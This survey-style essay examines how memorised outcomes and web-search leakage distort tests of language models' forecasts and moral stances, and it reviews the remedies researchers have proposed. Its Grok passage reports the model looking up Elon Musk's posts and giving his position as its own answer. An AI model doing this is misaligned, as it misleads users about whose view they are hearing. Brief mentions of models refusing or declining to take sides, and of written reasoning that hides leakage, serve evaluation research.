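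Good control models are hard to find because their cutoff must come before all the questions, which usually makes them older than the tested model and puts them at a different distance from the events. Zhang and Stadie recommend choosing the control before looking at any result, based on how similarly the two models perform on questions about events after both cutoffs. They also check whether the models' scores move in parallel over that period. Neither step can confirm that the scores would also have moved in parallel before the tested model's cutoff, because the tester doesn't know how that model would have scored on the earlier questions without memorized answers.

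Both methods work with any score that has fixed limits, including accuracy, but a stance has no outcome to score against. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) takes an approach closer to that of Roberts and colleagues. It uses the probabilities a model gives to answer tokens to estimate how strongly the model recalls each outcome, then tests whether its forecasts are more informative where recall is stronger. However, heavily reported events may be easier both to recall and to forecast without recall. The paper repeats the analysis on events after the cutoff as a placebo, but recall should be near zero for all of them, which leaves little variation to test. GitHub counts vary on both sides of the cutoff, so they make a better placebo.

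### Planting outcomes in a model

Zhang and Stadie tested their estimators by creating leakage of a known size. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open model, on about 95 million more tokens each. Most of this was ordinary text, but they mixed in news-style articles about forecasting questions that had resolved before April 2026. One copy's articles stated the outcomes, while the other copy got matching articles with the outcomes removed, so both were trained on recent events but only one was trained on the answers.

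Zhang and Stadie dropped the questions that the original model already answered correctly with confidence, which left 988. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its articles. On questions with no copies, the two models' losses were almost identical. One copy lowered the informed model's loss by about 0.01 relative to the other's, 16 copies by about 0.04, and 64 copies by 0.063.

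The benefit was concentrated on the harder questions, as the formula predicts. With 64 copies, the informed model's benefit was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Across five levels of difficulty and two doses, the formula's predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval in seven of ten cases. The largest errors were on the hardest questions, where the model used less of what it had read and the formula overestimated the leakage.

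The usual check would have detected the planted outcomes here, since the gap was 0.053 for the informed model and 0.001 for the uninformed one. The estimated jump within 90 days of the April boundary was 0.052 for the informed model and 0.012 for the uninformed one. At a placebo date 120 days earlier, the informed model showed no significant jump. The uninformed model forecast the topics its articles covered better than the original model did, so it had learned from them, but this knowledge produced no clear jump.

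However, the informed model's jump was about twice its true average inflation of 0.024 per question. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the model became about nine percentage points less likely to say "yes" across all questions, including those it had not been trained on. This had little effect on its scores before the boundary, where most answers were "no", but it raised the loss by 0.028 on later questions, about 36% of which resolved "yes". Part of the jump therefore came from worse scores on later questions rather than inflated scores on earlier ones. A commercial model's jump could also have both causes, so it is safer to treat the jump as evidence of contamination than to subtract it from the earlier scores.

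The experiment used only one model, fine-tuned with a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The planted articles also stopped sharply at the boundary, so the experiment did not test what happens when news enters the training data gradually.

### Results for commercial models

Zhang and Stadie first applied the method where others had already documented contamination. On LiveCodeBench, they compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with control models whose cutoffs came after all the problems. GPT-4o's success rate fell 9.0 percentage points more than the controls' at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude's fell 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant jump at the other dates tested, although Claude's became marginally significant once Zhang and Stadie separated easy problems from hard ones. These same problems lost their pattern in *Test of Time*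 after being rewritten. The formula accounts for this if rewriting lowers w by making a memorized solution harder to use.

The method worked less well on four newer models with cutoffs in 2024, and did not clearly detect leakage in any of them. GPT-5's result was significantly negative, at −11.9 points, which ordinary leakage cannot explain. The controls improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so the assumption of parallel change failed.

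Zhang and Stadie found one signal on forecasting questions. The table gives the main estimates in Brier points, and positive values suggest leakage. The last column shows the smallest true effect the test would detect at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Boundary tested | Compared with | Estimate (95% interval) | Detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | MiniMax-M3, Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.009 (−0.055 to 0.055) | 0.077 |
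| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | MiniMax-M3, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.022 (−0.092 to 0.066) | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | MiniMax-M3, Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.051 (−0.130 to 0.007) | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | MiniMax-M3, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.034 (−0.007 to 0.070) | 0.053 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | Archived forecasts by GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 | 0.078 (0.057 to 0.124) | not given |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | July 2025 | GPT-5 | 0.020 (−0.063 to 0.074) | 0.098 |

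The signal for GPT-5.5 appeared in a comparison with forecasts that two older OpenAI models had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes were known. Those forecasts are an unusually good control because they cannot contain leaked outcomes. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 are worse controls because their cutoffs are in January 2026. They may have memorized many of the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, and comparing it with them would then subtract the shared leakage.

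The timing of the jump also fits. If GPT-5.5's memorized outcomes stop on 1 December, moving the assumed boundary later should reduce the jump to 0.036 at 30 days and 0.007 at 60 days. Zhang and Stadie measured 0.037 and 0.005. Moving the boundary 60 days earlier gave −0.017 instead of the expected 0.042, but only 18 questions remained before that boundary.

The main estimate, a jump of 0.078 at the cutoff, calls for caution because it rests on 60 questions from before the cutoff. Placebo jumps, measured at dates without a cutoff, were as large as 0.048. Some were statistically significant, including one of 0.030 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the confidence intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The stronger evidence is that 0.078 is well above every placebo. In Jia's test, which used different questions, GPT-5.5 mostly stopped recalling outcomes after June 2025, which makes a sharp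 break in December somewhat surprising. The result is good evidence of leakage in backtests on events shortly before December 2025, but the test is worth repeating with more questions.

The last row of the table comes from a test of five models against GPT-5. The usual check found a positive gap for all five, as large as 0.060, but none was significantly positive after the adjustment. MiniMax-M3's gap fell from a significant 0.039 to zero. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a deliberately weak control, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055 but was still not significant. Qwen3.5's cutoff is known only to be some time in 2026, so the model may have memorized outcomes on both sides of the July 2025 boundary. The test would miss leakage that was equal on both sides.

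These null results do not show that the models' training data was free of reports of the outcomes. In the planted experiment, 16 articles per question improved the score by about 0.04, which is less than any of these tests could detect. A model could therefore have passed even if its training data included a dozen reports of each outcome.

Zhang and Stadie recommend waiting, where possible, for outcomes that do not yet exist. This removes leakage through the weights without any of these assumptions, but the recency effect remains. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's stated cutoff is about two months later than GPT-6 Astra's. If Claude Fable 5.1 forecasts events from autumn 2026 slightly better, the reason may be two more months of news rather than greater skill.

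## How web search lets later information in

A model whose training stopped before an event lacks the news it needs to judge that event well, and may even deny that it happened. Testers therefore often let models search the web or give them background articles, which can help a great deal. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a forecasting system in August 2025 on prediction markets that were still open. The system ran on OpenAI's o3, whose stated cutoff was more than a year earlier. On the 64 markets that closed within two weeks, its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.10 with search. Without search it was 0.36, worse than answering 50% every time.

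The system could not look up those outcomes because they did not exist yet, but in a backtest the outcomes have already happened. Suppose a tester in December 2026 asks Claude Fable 5.1 to forecast the Swiss fireworks vote as of July. The model's weights do not contain the result, but an ordinary web search would find it. Testers usually restrict the search engine to pages dated before the forecast date, but this works badly.

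### An audit of date filters

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date filters fail. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected up to about 100 pages per question. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 questions.

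The model gpt-oss-120b then graded each page for later information, from 0 (nothing relevant) to 4 (the page reveals the answer). It received the question, the correct answer, the cutoff date and the page's text. Two people graded 134 of the pages as a check. Their grades matched the model's on 76% of these, counting grades 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

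About a third of the pages each search engine returned contained something from after the cutoff. Some of this was trivial, such as a later year in a copyright notice, so the grades are more informative. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each grade.

| Later information on at least one page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the question's topic (grade 1 or higher) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
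| A weak hint (2 or higher) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Strong evidence (3 or higher) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These shares are high partly because one leaking page among a hundred is enough to count. A model that opens five pages would encounter fewer leaks. Leaks were also less common for recent questions. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, but 27% did when it was in 2025, probably because newer pages had less time to change.

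El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on gpt-oss-120b's forecasts using 93 yes/no questions from 2025, after the model's cutoff. For each question, Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only leak-free pages. It improved to 0.108 with only the pages graded 3 or 4. Pages graded 4 alone gave 0.129, which is surprisingly poor given that they contained the answer. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the model needed the other pages as corroboration. They also told the model in the prompt that the conditions for a "yes" had not yet been met, which may have led it to distrust reports to the contrary.

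The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 shows how much leaks can help, but it overstates their effect on a typical backtest. Each of these questions had a page with the answer, and the model read the leaked pages without the 70 or so harmless ones found alongside them.

The leak-free pages also hardly helped, possibly because the queries were fixed in advance. When Alur and colleagues ran a few fixed queries on the weaker of two search services, their system did barely better than with no search. It did clearly better when it could choose its own follow-up searches on the stronger service. A poor search tool may therefore expose a test to leaks without otherwise helping the model much.

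### How old pages reveal later events

The most obvious cause is that publishers update pages without changing their address or original date. One question in the audit, with a cutoff in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database of missile launches first published in 2017 but listing launches up to 2023. Pages with live data have the same problem. Alur and colleagues asked a search service about a company's shares as of July 2024, and it returned the July 2025 price from a live panel on a finance site.

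A website can also add new material around an unchanged article. For the same missile question, Google returned a 2016 article whose main text contained no later information. But a panel of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023, which answered the question.

Some pages carry the wrong date. One was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Testers who check each page's printed date as a second safeguard, after the search engine's filter, would let this page through.

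Leaks are hardest to remove when a page reveals the outcome by omission. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. It listed no such war, so a reader could infer that the answer was no. A filter that looks for sentences reporting the outcome would find nothing to delete. El Lahib and colleagues never graded such omissions above 3, because even a thorough source may leave something out.

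### Later knowledge in rankings and revised data

Even if every page dates from before the cutoff, the choice of pages can reveal what happened next. A search engine limited to pages from 2018 still ranks them with today's software, which reflects what people now find important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the dates restricted to before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, although that date became closely tied to American elections only in 2021, when rioters stormed the Capitol.

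These examples are only suggestive, because nobody can rerun the searches on Google as it was in 2018. But the mechanism is plausible, and a model could exploit it without finding any later facts. If a search for a small Swiss town mostly returned old articles about its dam, the model might reasonably raise its estimate of the probability that the dam would fail.

Statistical agencies revise their numbers, which causes a similar problem. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, re-examined a study of ERA, a Google system that uses language models to write forecasting software. The study had reported that ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations in the 2024/25 season had 11% lower error than the combined forecast published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

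The CDC's forecasters worked in real time from preliminary counts, some of them badly wrong. ERA made its forecasts afterwards, from the corrected counts. The two did equally well where corrections changed the latest count by 1% or less, but ERA's error was 31% lower where they changed it by more than 25%. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of ERA's advantage.

ERA may still forecast well, since a revised version competed in real time the following season and came first for all three diseases tested. But a backtest on economic or health data needs the figures as they stood on the forecast date. A date filter cannot supply them, because a table of hospital admissions for December 2024 looks the same whether it holds the first count or the corrected one.

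### Filtering pages with a second model

One remedy keeps the live web but has a second model check each page before the forecaster sees it. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, gave the checking model the question, the date and the correct answer, and had it remove anything that was dated too late or gave the answer away. They tested five models on 61 past questions, with and without the filter. The filter lowered scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 64 to 33.

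Much of that fall must come from removing leakage, but a filter given the answer can also remove legitimate evidence. In one case, it blocked a correct forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, but would have let a wrong forecast through. Removing correct forecasts this way makes the remaining evidence more misleading, so the scores may be too low.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) avoided this by hiding both the question and the answer from the checking model, which judged only whether the text was public before the forecast date. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages because they contained later information, as well as pages whose timing it could not establish. All the checking cost about $1,200. When the same model rechecked 3,087 pages with more reasoning, it reached the same decision on 95.7%.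 Only 14 pages passed the first check but failed the second. The checks were therefore consistent, though the model could have made the same mistake twice.

Alur and colleagues compared their checking model with human judgment on 502 search results. Of the 81 results the model flagged, only 16 were real leaks. They trusted the results it passed because only 9 of those 421 contained a leak. But only 25 of all 502 results contained leaks, and the model missed more than a third of them.

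In the main tests, removing every flagged forecast hardly changed the score. The checks mattered more when gpt-oss-120b was the forecaster. It appeared to beat all six other models until the researchers found that 17% of its searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions. Leakage can therefore change which model looks best as well as inflate scores.

Filtering pages one by one does not correct the ranking of the results. Paleka and colleagues point out that it also introduces a bias. Suppose an article predicted in July that the fireworks ban would fail, and the newspaper later added the result. A filter discards the whole page, so the model never sees a misleading prediction that a real forecaster in July would have read.

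### Frozen pages and keyword search

A safer approach is to save the pages before the outcome is known. The company FutureSearch does this for its benchmark, introduced in *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025). Each question comes with thousands of saved web pages, and the model can search only those. The second edition, described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), has 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 10,100 pages per question. Every model searches the same pages, so testers can repeat a run exactly and detect small differences in skill.

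The saved pages limit what a model can find, and somebody has to collect them in time. The questions also go out of date as newer models train on the outcomes. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff in January 2026, seemed to use knowledge from after October 2025. FutureSearch therefore has to keep producing new editions. It says the third now has 2,386 questions. When that edition had 1,907 questions, one full run cost about $2,000, and over $6,000 for the newest models at their highest settings, according to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026).

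Search rankings can reflect later events even when the pages are frozen. In the first two editions, the search tool ranked pages using a live Google search and then dropped every page outside the collection, so pages that became important later could still rise to the top. Paleka and colleagues suggest a simple keyword search instead, which doesn't use information about later events. It counts how often the query's words appear in each document and gives rare words more weight, but it may miss relevant articles that use different words.

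Wang and colleagues tested how much this reduces accuracy. Their archive holds about 20 million news pages that Common Crawl had captured before 1 July 2026, along with old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. Because Common Crawl collects news continuously, they could assemble the archive after the events. They asked eight models 287 questions as of 1 July, under four search conditions. Converted to Brier scores, where lower is better, GPT-6 Astra's results were 0.209 with no search, 0.180 with keyword search of the archive, 0.174 with filtered web search, and 0.173 with both kinds of search.

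Averaged over the models, the archive alone gave about four-fifths of the benefit of using both sources. It did worst on technology, health and culture, where the decisive information is often on a company's or regulator's own site. Filtered web search scored slightly higher than the archive for all eight models. Better coverage or a few remaining leaks may explain the difference, but its small size limits how much leakage could have contributed.

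Wang and colleagues' claim that the archive cannot leak later information is nearly right, but their choice of Wikipedia articles could hint slightly at what became important, as a search ranking does. They chose the articles when they wrote the questions, which was after the forecast date and, in some cases, when the outcomes were already visible.

The easiest way to stop search from letting later information in is to turn it off, but this changes what the test measures. Without search, Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of the eight models, yet it fell behind three others when all of them could use both sources. It read less than one page per question, while the models that gained most read many. A test without search is therefore a poor guide to which model will forecast best with it.

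### Opinions found by searching

A model that searches the web can also find other people's judgments. In forecasting, these are often useful enough to make the model look skilled. On a set of questions taken from prediction markets, Alur and colleagues found that showing a model the market's price, without any search, improved its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.103. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have scored better by copying it. Both Alur and colleagues and Wang and colleagues block prediction-market sites for this reason.

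No such list of sites exists for opinions. If a tester asks a model with web search whether Switzerland should ban noisy fireworks, the model may find a columnist's opinion and present it as its own. Date filters and frozen collections do not prevent this, because the model can also copy an opinion from a column published before the vote.

In July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. The log of its work showed that it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok did not look up Musk. Journalists at TechCrunch saw similar searches when they asked about immigration and abortion.

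Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later, saying that when Grok was asked what it thought, it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was made by xAI, and so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

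A tester who recorded only the word "Israel" would have counted it as Grok's stance. We don't know whether Grok would have answered differently without Musk's posts, but a comparison with search turned off could have shown this. The searches reveal a disposition to defer to the company's owner, but they don't show how the model weighs the interests of Israelis and Palestinians. xAI's new instruction named only a few sources to disregard, so the model could still borrow from any other commentator.

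Testers who study stances with search turned on should therefore keep the full log of queries and pages.

### Giving the model a fact sheet

The alternative is to turn search off and give the model a short, neutral description of the event. For the fireworks vote, this description might state which fireworks the proposal covers, which exceptions it allows and when it would take effect. It would leave out editorials, party recommendations and the result. The model then has the facts it needs, and every model tested has the same ones.

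This is only a partial remedy, because the wording can favour one side. Swissinfo's headline before the vote referred to "fireworks restrictions", while Reuters wrote afterwards that the Swiss had voted to "ban noisy fireworks". Both are fair descriptions, but "restrictions" sounds milder, and "noisy" suggests a reason for the ban. The choice of facts matters as much. A sheet that gives the number of animals injured each year but not the number of jobs in the fireworks trade favours one side, even if every sentence in it is true. A writer who knows how the debate turned out may also pick the facts that proved decisive, much as a modern search engine does with old pages.

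Testers can reduce these problems by writing the sheet before the outcome is known and asking people from both sides to correct it. They can also prepare several versions that vary the wording, the order of the facts and which side's concerns come first. If a model supports the ban when the sheet uses the word "restrictions" but opposes it when the sheet uses "ban", its answer depends too much on the wording to count as a stance on fireworks. If the answer stays the same across all versions, it probably did not come from the sheet, though the model may still be repeating an opinion from its training data.

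## Instructed ignorance and models trained only on old text

A fact sheet controls what a model reads about an event during a test, but the model may also have learned about the event in training. Testers can rule this out only by using events after the model's training cutoff, and a newly released model has just a few weeks or months of such events. Researchers have therefore tried to create earlier cutoffs. Some instruct a model to ignore everything after a chosen date, or hide the names and dates it might recognize. Others train a new model only on old text.

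### Instructions to ignore later knowledge

A tester whose model was trained into December 2026 could tell it to assume that today is 1 July, then ask how the Swiss fireworks vote will go. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested this kind of instruction on GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023. They first measured how much the model had memorized about the US economy by asking it for statistics, giving only the name and date of each. Before the cutoff, its unemployment rates were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points, and its daily closing values for the S&P 500 share index by 0.6%. After the cutoff, the errors rose to 0.26 points and 16.9%. They found no sign of recall after the cutoff, although they had only 17 months of data from that period for the monthly statistics.

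They then asked for quarterly US growth figures and told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010. When only the system prompt contained this limit, the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of the quarters after 2010, as often as in the earlier ones. When the user's message repeated the limit, the model refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right about 69% of the other 13. On the S&P 500, telling the model in the user's message to use nothing from after the previous day raised its error only from 0.61% to 0.81%.

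Even a large drop in accuracy would not show that the model had stopped using what it knew. The tester wants the answer the model would give if it had been trained only on information up to a certain date, but an instruction changes only the prompt, so the answer still comes from weights that reflect later information. If the model predicts that the fireworks ban will pass, it may have reasoned well from July's news or recalled the result, and if it predicts that the ban will fail, it may have made an honest mistake or imitated somebody who doesn't know. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any answer to the instruction is compatible with any answer the model would have given if its training had stopped at that date. The same holds for a model fine-tuned to forget, unless the tester can examine its weights.

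This result concerns what outputs can prove, and does not make every explanation equally likely. When a model gets 98% of growth figures right, recall is by far the best explanation.

The problem also affects judgments. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about the housing market, which a model might call optimistic if it didn't know about the 2008 crash but negative if it did. A model asked for its July view of the fireworks ban may judge the ban more favourably because it knows that almost 60% of voters backed it.

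Instructions work best when the question is directly about the thing to be ignored. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues gave three models earlier cutoffs and asked three kinds of question:

- Factual questions concerned something that had since changed, such as who was US president. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time.
- Semantic questions concerned words with a newer meaning, such as "TikTok". The models moved towards the older meaning about 70% of the time.
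- Counterfactual questions concerned the consequences of a later event. With a cutoff of 2018, for example, a model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them. The models switched only about 19.2% of the time.

Most forecasting questions resemble the Olympics example because their answers depend on later events that the questions don't mention. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, did much better on the counterfactual questions. DeepSeek-R1 switched about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. But a model can answer 2020 by working out what somebody in 2018 would have said, which is a way of imitating ignorance.

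Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found that reasoning models did worse in a test closer to a real backtest. They told nine models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023, then compared Brier scores on Metaculus questions that resolved before all the models' cutoffs with scores on questions that resolved after them. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in scores, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. When the models had to reason step by step, the remaining gap was 0.097 for reasoning models and 0.067 for the others. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so reading it would not have revealed the leakage.

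Some of the remaining gap may be due to the later questions being harder, which is the problem that Zhang and Stadie's estimators address. Questions from late 2024 allow a better comparison. On these, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff is around the end of that period, scored better (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose cutoff is September 2024. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1. Part of DeepSeek's advantage in late 2024 may still come from legitimate knowledge of background news from those months.

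In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in individual answers. They told models to assume an earlier date and asked for a share price one year after it, the date of an unpredictable event such as a shipwreck, or notable research papers already published. For prices and events, they counted only cases where the model could recall the answer when asked normally. An answer counted as leaked if it gave a price within 3% of the true one, the correct event date, or a paper not yet published on the assumed date. The table shows the leakage rates with the assumed date alone and with an added instruction not to use later information.

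| Task | Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price one year later | Date only | 87% | 87% | 36% |
| Share price one year later | Added instruction | 7% | 44% | 6% |
| Event one week later | Date only | 67% | 60% | 97% |
| Event one week later | Added instruction | 38% | 27% | 98% |
| Event one year later | Date only | 12% | 28% | 86% |
| Event one year later | Added instruction | 4% | 2% | 72% |
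| Research papers | Date only | 82% | 66% | 78% |
| Research papers | Added instruction | 86% | 81% | 77% |

GPT-4o's fall from 87% to 7% on share prices came partly from naming implausible prices. Its forecasts differed from human analysts' by an average of $72 with the date alone and $491 with the instruction. Leakage was also higher for events a week after the assumed date than for those a year after it, so instructions are least reliable just after that date, when a tester would have the most relevant background news.

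### Hiding names and dates

A tester can instead remove the details that let a model recognize an event. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in executives' opening statements to investors, then asked GPT-4o which company each statement came from and when it was made. It identified every statement by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, 66% of those by large companies overall and 31% of those by small ones. It correctly named the furniture maker Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from one masked text about delayed shipments and retail sales.

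Masking hides a company's identity better in short texts. GPT-4o identified companies in the largest size group from a single masked headline 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% by chance. However, a model that fails to name the company may still recognize the industry or the state of the economy, so the failure doesn't prove that masking worked.

A model can correctly identify a masked company without having memorized the text. Given a month's masked headlines about one company, GPT-4o named the company 21% of the time when the headlines came from before its cutoff and 29% of the time when they came from after it, although the later figure covers only 133 cases. It must have inferred the companies in the later headlines from what it already knew about them. With headlines from before the cutoff, the danger is that a model that identifies the company can also recall what happened next.

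Masking is even less useful for studying values. If a tester removes "Switzerland" and the date from the fireworks proposal, the model may not recognize the vote, but it will still recognize fireworks, frightened animals and personal freedom, and can repeat any opinions it has memorized about them.

### Models trained on old text

A model trained only on old text does not need to ignore later events. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They chose that cutoff because works published through 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

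To check the cutoff, they measured how well the model predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They used bits per byte, which, like perplexity, is higher when a model predicts a text less well. It averages over bytes instead of tokens, so it can be compared between models that split text into tokens differently. Bits per byte rose for events after the cutoff, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

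Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. They showed pairs of old-text and modern models a few example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, but they solved some problems, and larger models did better. All their correct programs were one line long or small changes to an example. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This result is modest, but it is cleaner evidence of generalization than most modern programming tests offer, because the model cannot have memorized the answer from Python code.

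The supposedly old training text included some newer material. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could give information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the current version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can enter through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. It can also enter when scanned pages are transcribed, because transcription systems built on modern language models sometimes insert modern facts.

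For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They measured its surprise at events from Wikipedia's timelines. The surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, as it did for talkie, while a modern Llama model's surprise stayed roughly flat. The Llama result makes it unlikely that the rise occurred because later events are harder to describe. However, the scored text included the year, so some of the rise may come from the unfamiliar dates.

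They also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. In the table, the lower figure counts answers with both the correct year and correct further information, while the higher figure counts all answers with correct further information, regardless of the year.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, before post-training | 2.9–8.8% | 0.0–0.3% |
| talkie, chat version | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
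| 1913 model, before post-training | 0.9–6.1% | 0.0–0.4% |
| 1913 model, chat version | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |

The low figures after the cutoff are only partly reassuring, because a model that can explain only a fifth of the events it should know may also fail to reveal most of the later information that leaked into its training text. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials. The library catalogue dated every volume by the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

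### What an old model's moral verdicts show

With a model whose training data ends in 1930, testers can draw questions from almost a century of later events. For example, they could describe seat-belt laws and ask whether governments should pass them. The model could not have read an editorial on the subject unless one had leaked into its training data. Invented events give similar protection against memorization with any model. Old questions such as the fireworks ban lack this protection, because American cities were already restricting Fourth of July fireworks before the First World War.

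In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and police permits for guns. One concerned a married woman who takes a job even though her husband can support the household. They had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete each sentence with a verdict and a reason. For each one, they sampled 25 answers and generally chose a reference answer that matched the model's most common position.

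They then randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to one of the models. Each person talked with the model and predicted its answers to four of the sentences. Participants had up to three attempts at each, with feedback. A prediction scored 5 for the right side and reason, 3 for the right side with a different reason, and 1 for the wrong side. Average scores were 4.27 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. Because only the best attempt counted, these scores partly reflect learning from feedback. Participants also knew which model came from 1930, so they could do well by relying on a general idea of attitudes at the time.

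The experiment mainly measured how participants' views changed. Those who talked with talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. In the GPT-5.5 group, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

GPT-5.5 and talkie took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 subjects. This suggests that training text strongly affects a model's stances, but the two models also differ in size and post-training. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side until the researchers forced it to choose. They also picked some of the questions from those on which public opinion had changed most. Comparing talkie with its modern twin, as Yakura and colleagues suggest, would isolate the effect of the text much better.

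It is also unclear whose attitudes talkie's verdicts represent. The verdicts matched majority opinion in the oldest available polls on five of eight questions, while guessing would match about four. The polls date from 1936 or later, so some mismatches may reflect changes in opinion after the cutoff. The training text also over-represents people who could write and publish.

The verdicts do not separate a value from a memorized opinion. On interracial marriage, talkie answered that racial differences were hostile to harmony in marriage, but plenty of writers made that argument before 1931, so the answer could be memorized. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models of different sizes on Polish text from before 1918 and had two of them continue the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller one produced a stock antisemitic figure, a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, while the larger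 one wrote in the style of a population study, with invented and contradictory numbers. Both had learned how people wrote about the subject, but one continuation from each is weak evidence of a stable attitude that would carry over to other questions.

### Modern attitudes from post-training

A model trained only to continue old documents is hard to talk to, so its makers have to post-train it, which is easiest with a modern model's help. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie to prefer the ones Sonnet rated higher. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably makes its behaviour less true to the period. After the judging stage, the smaller version was answering in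 the numbered lists typical of modern web articles.

If a judge can pass on a preference for lists, it could also pass on moral attitudes. Claude was rating how well talkie followed instructions, but it may have rated offensive answers lower. The effect could be large, since Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning largely determines the values a model expresses. But *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that their internal representations of moral concepts had already formed in pretraining, and that post-training adjusted them selectively. A modern judge might therefore change an old model's answers about women's work without replacing the moral concepts it learned from old text.

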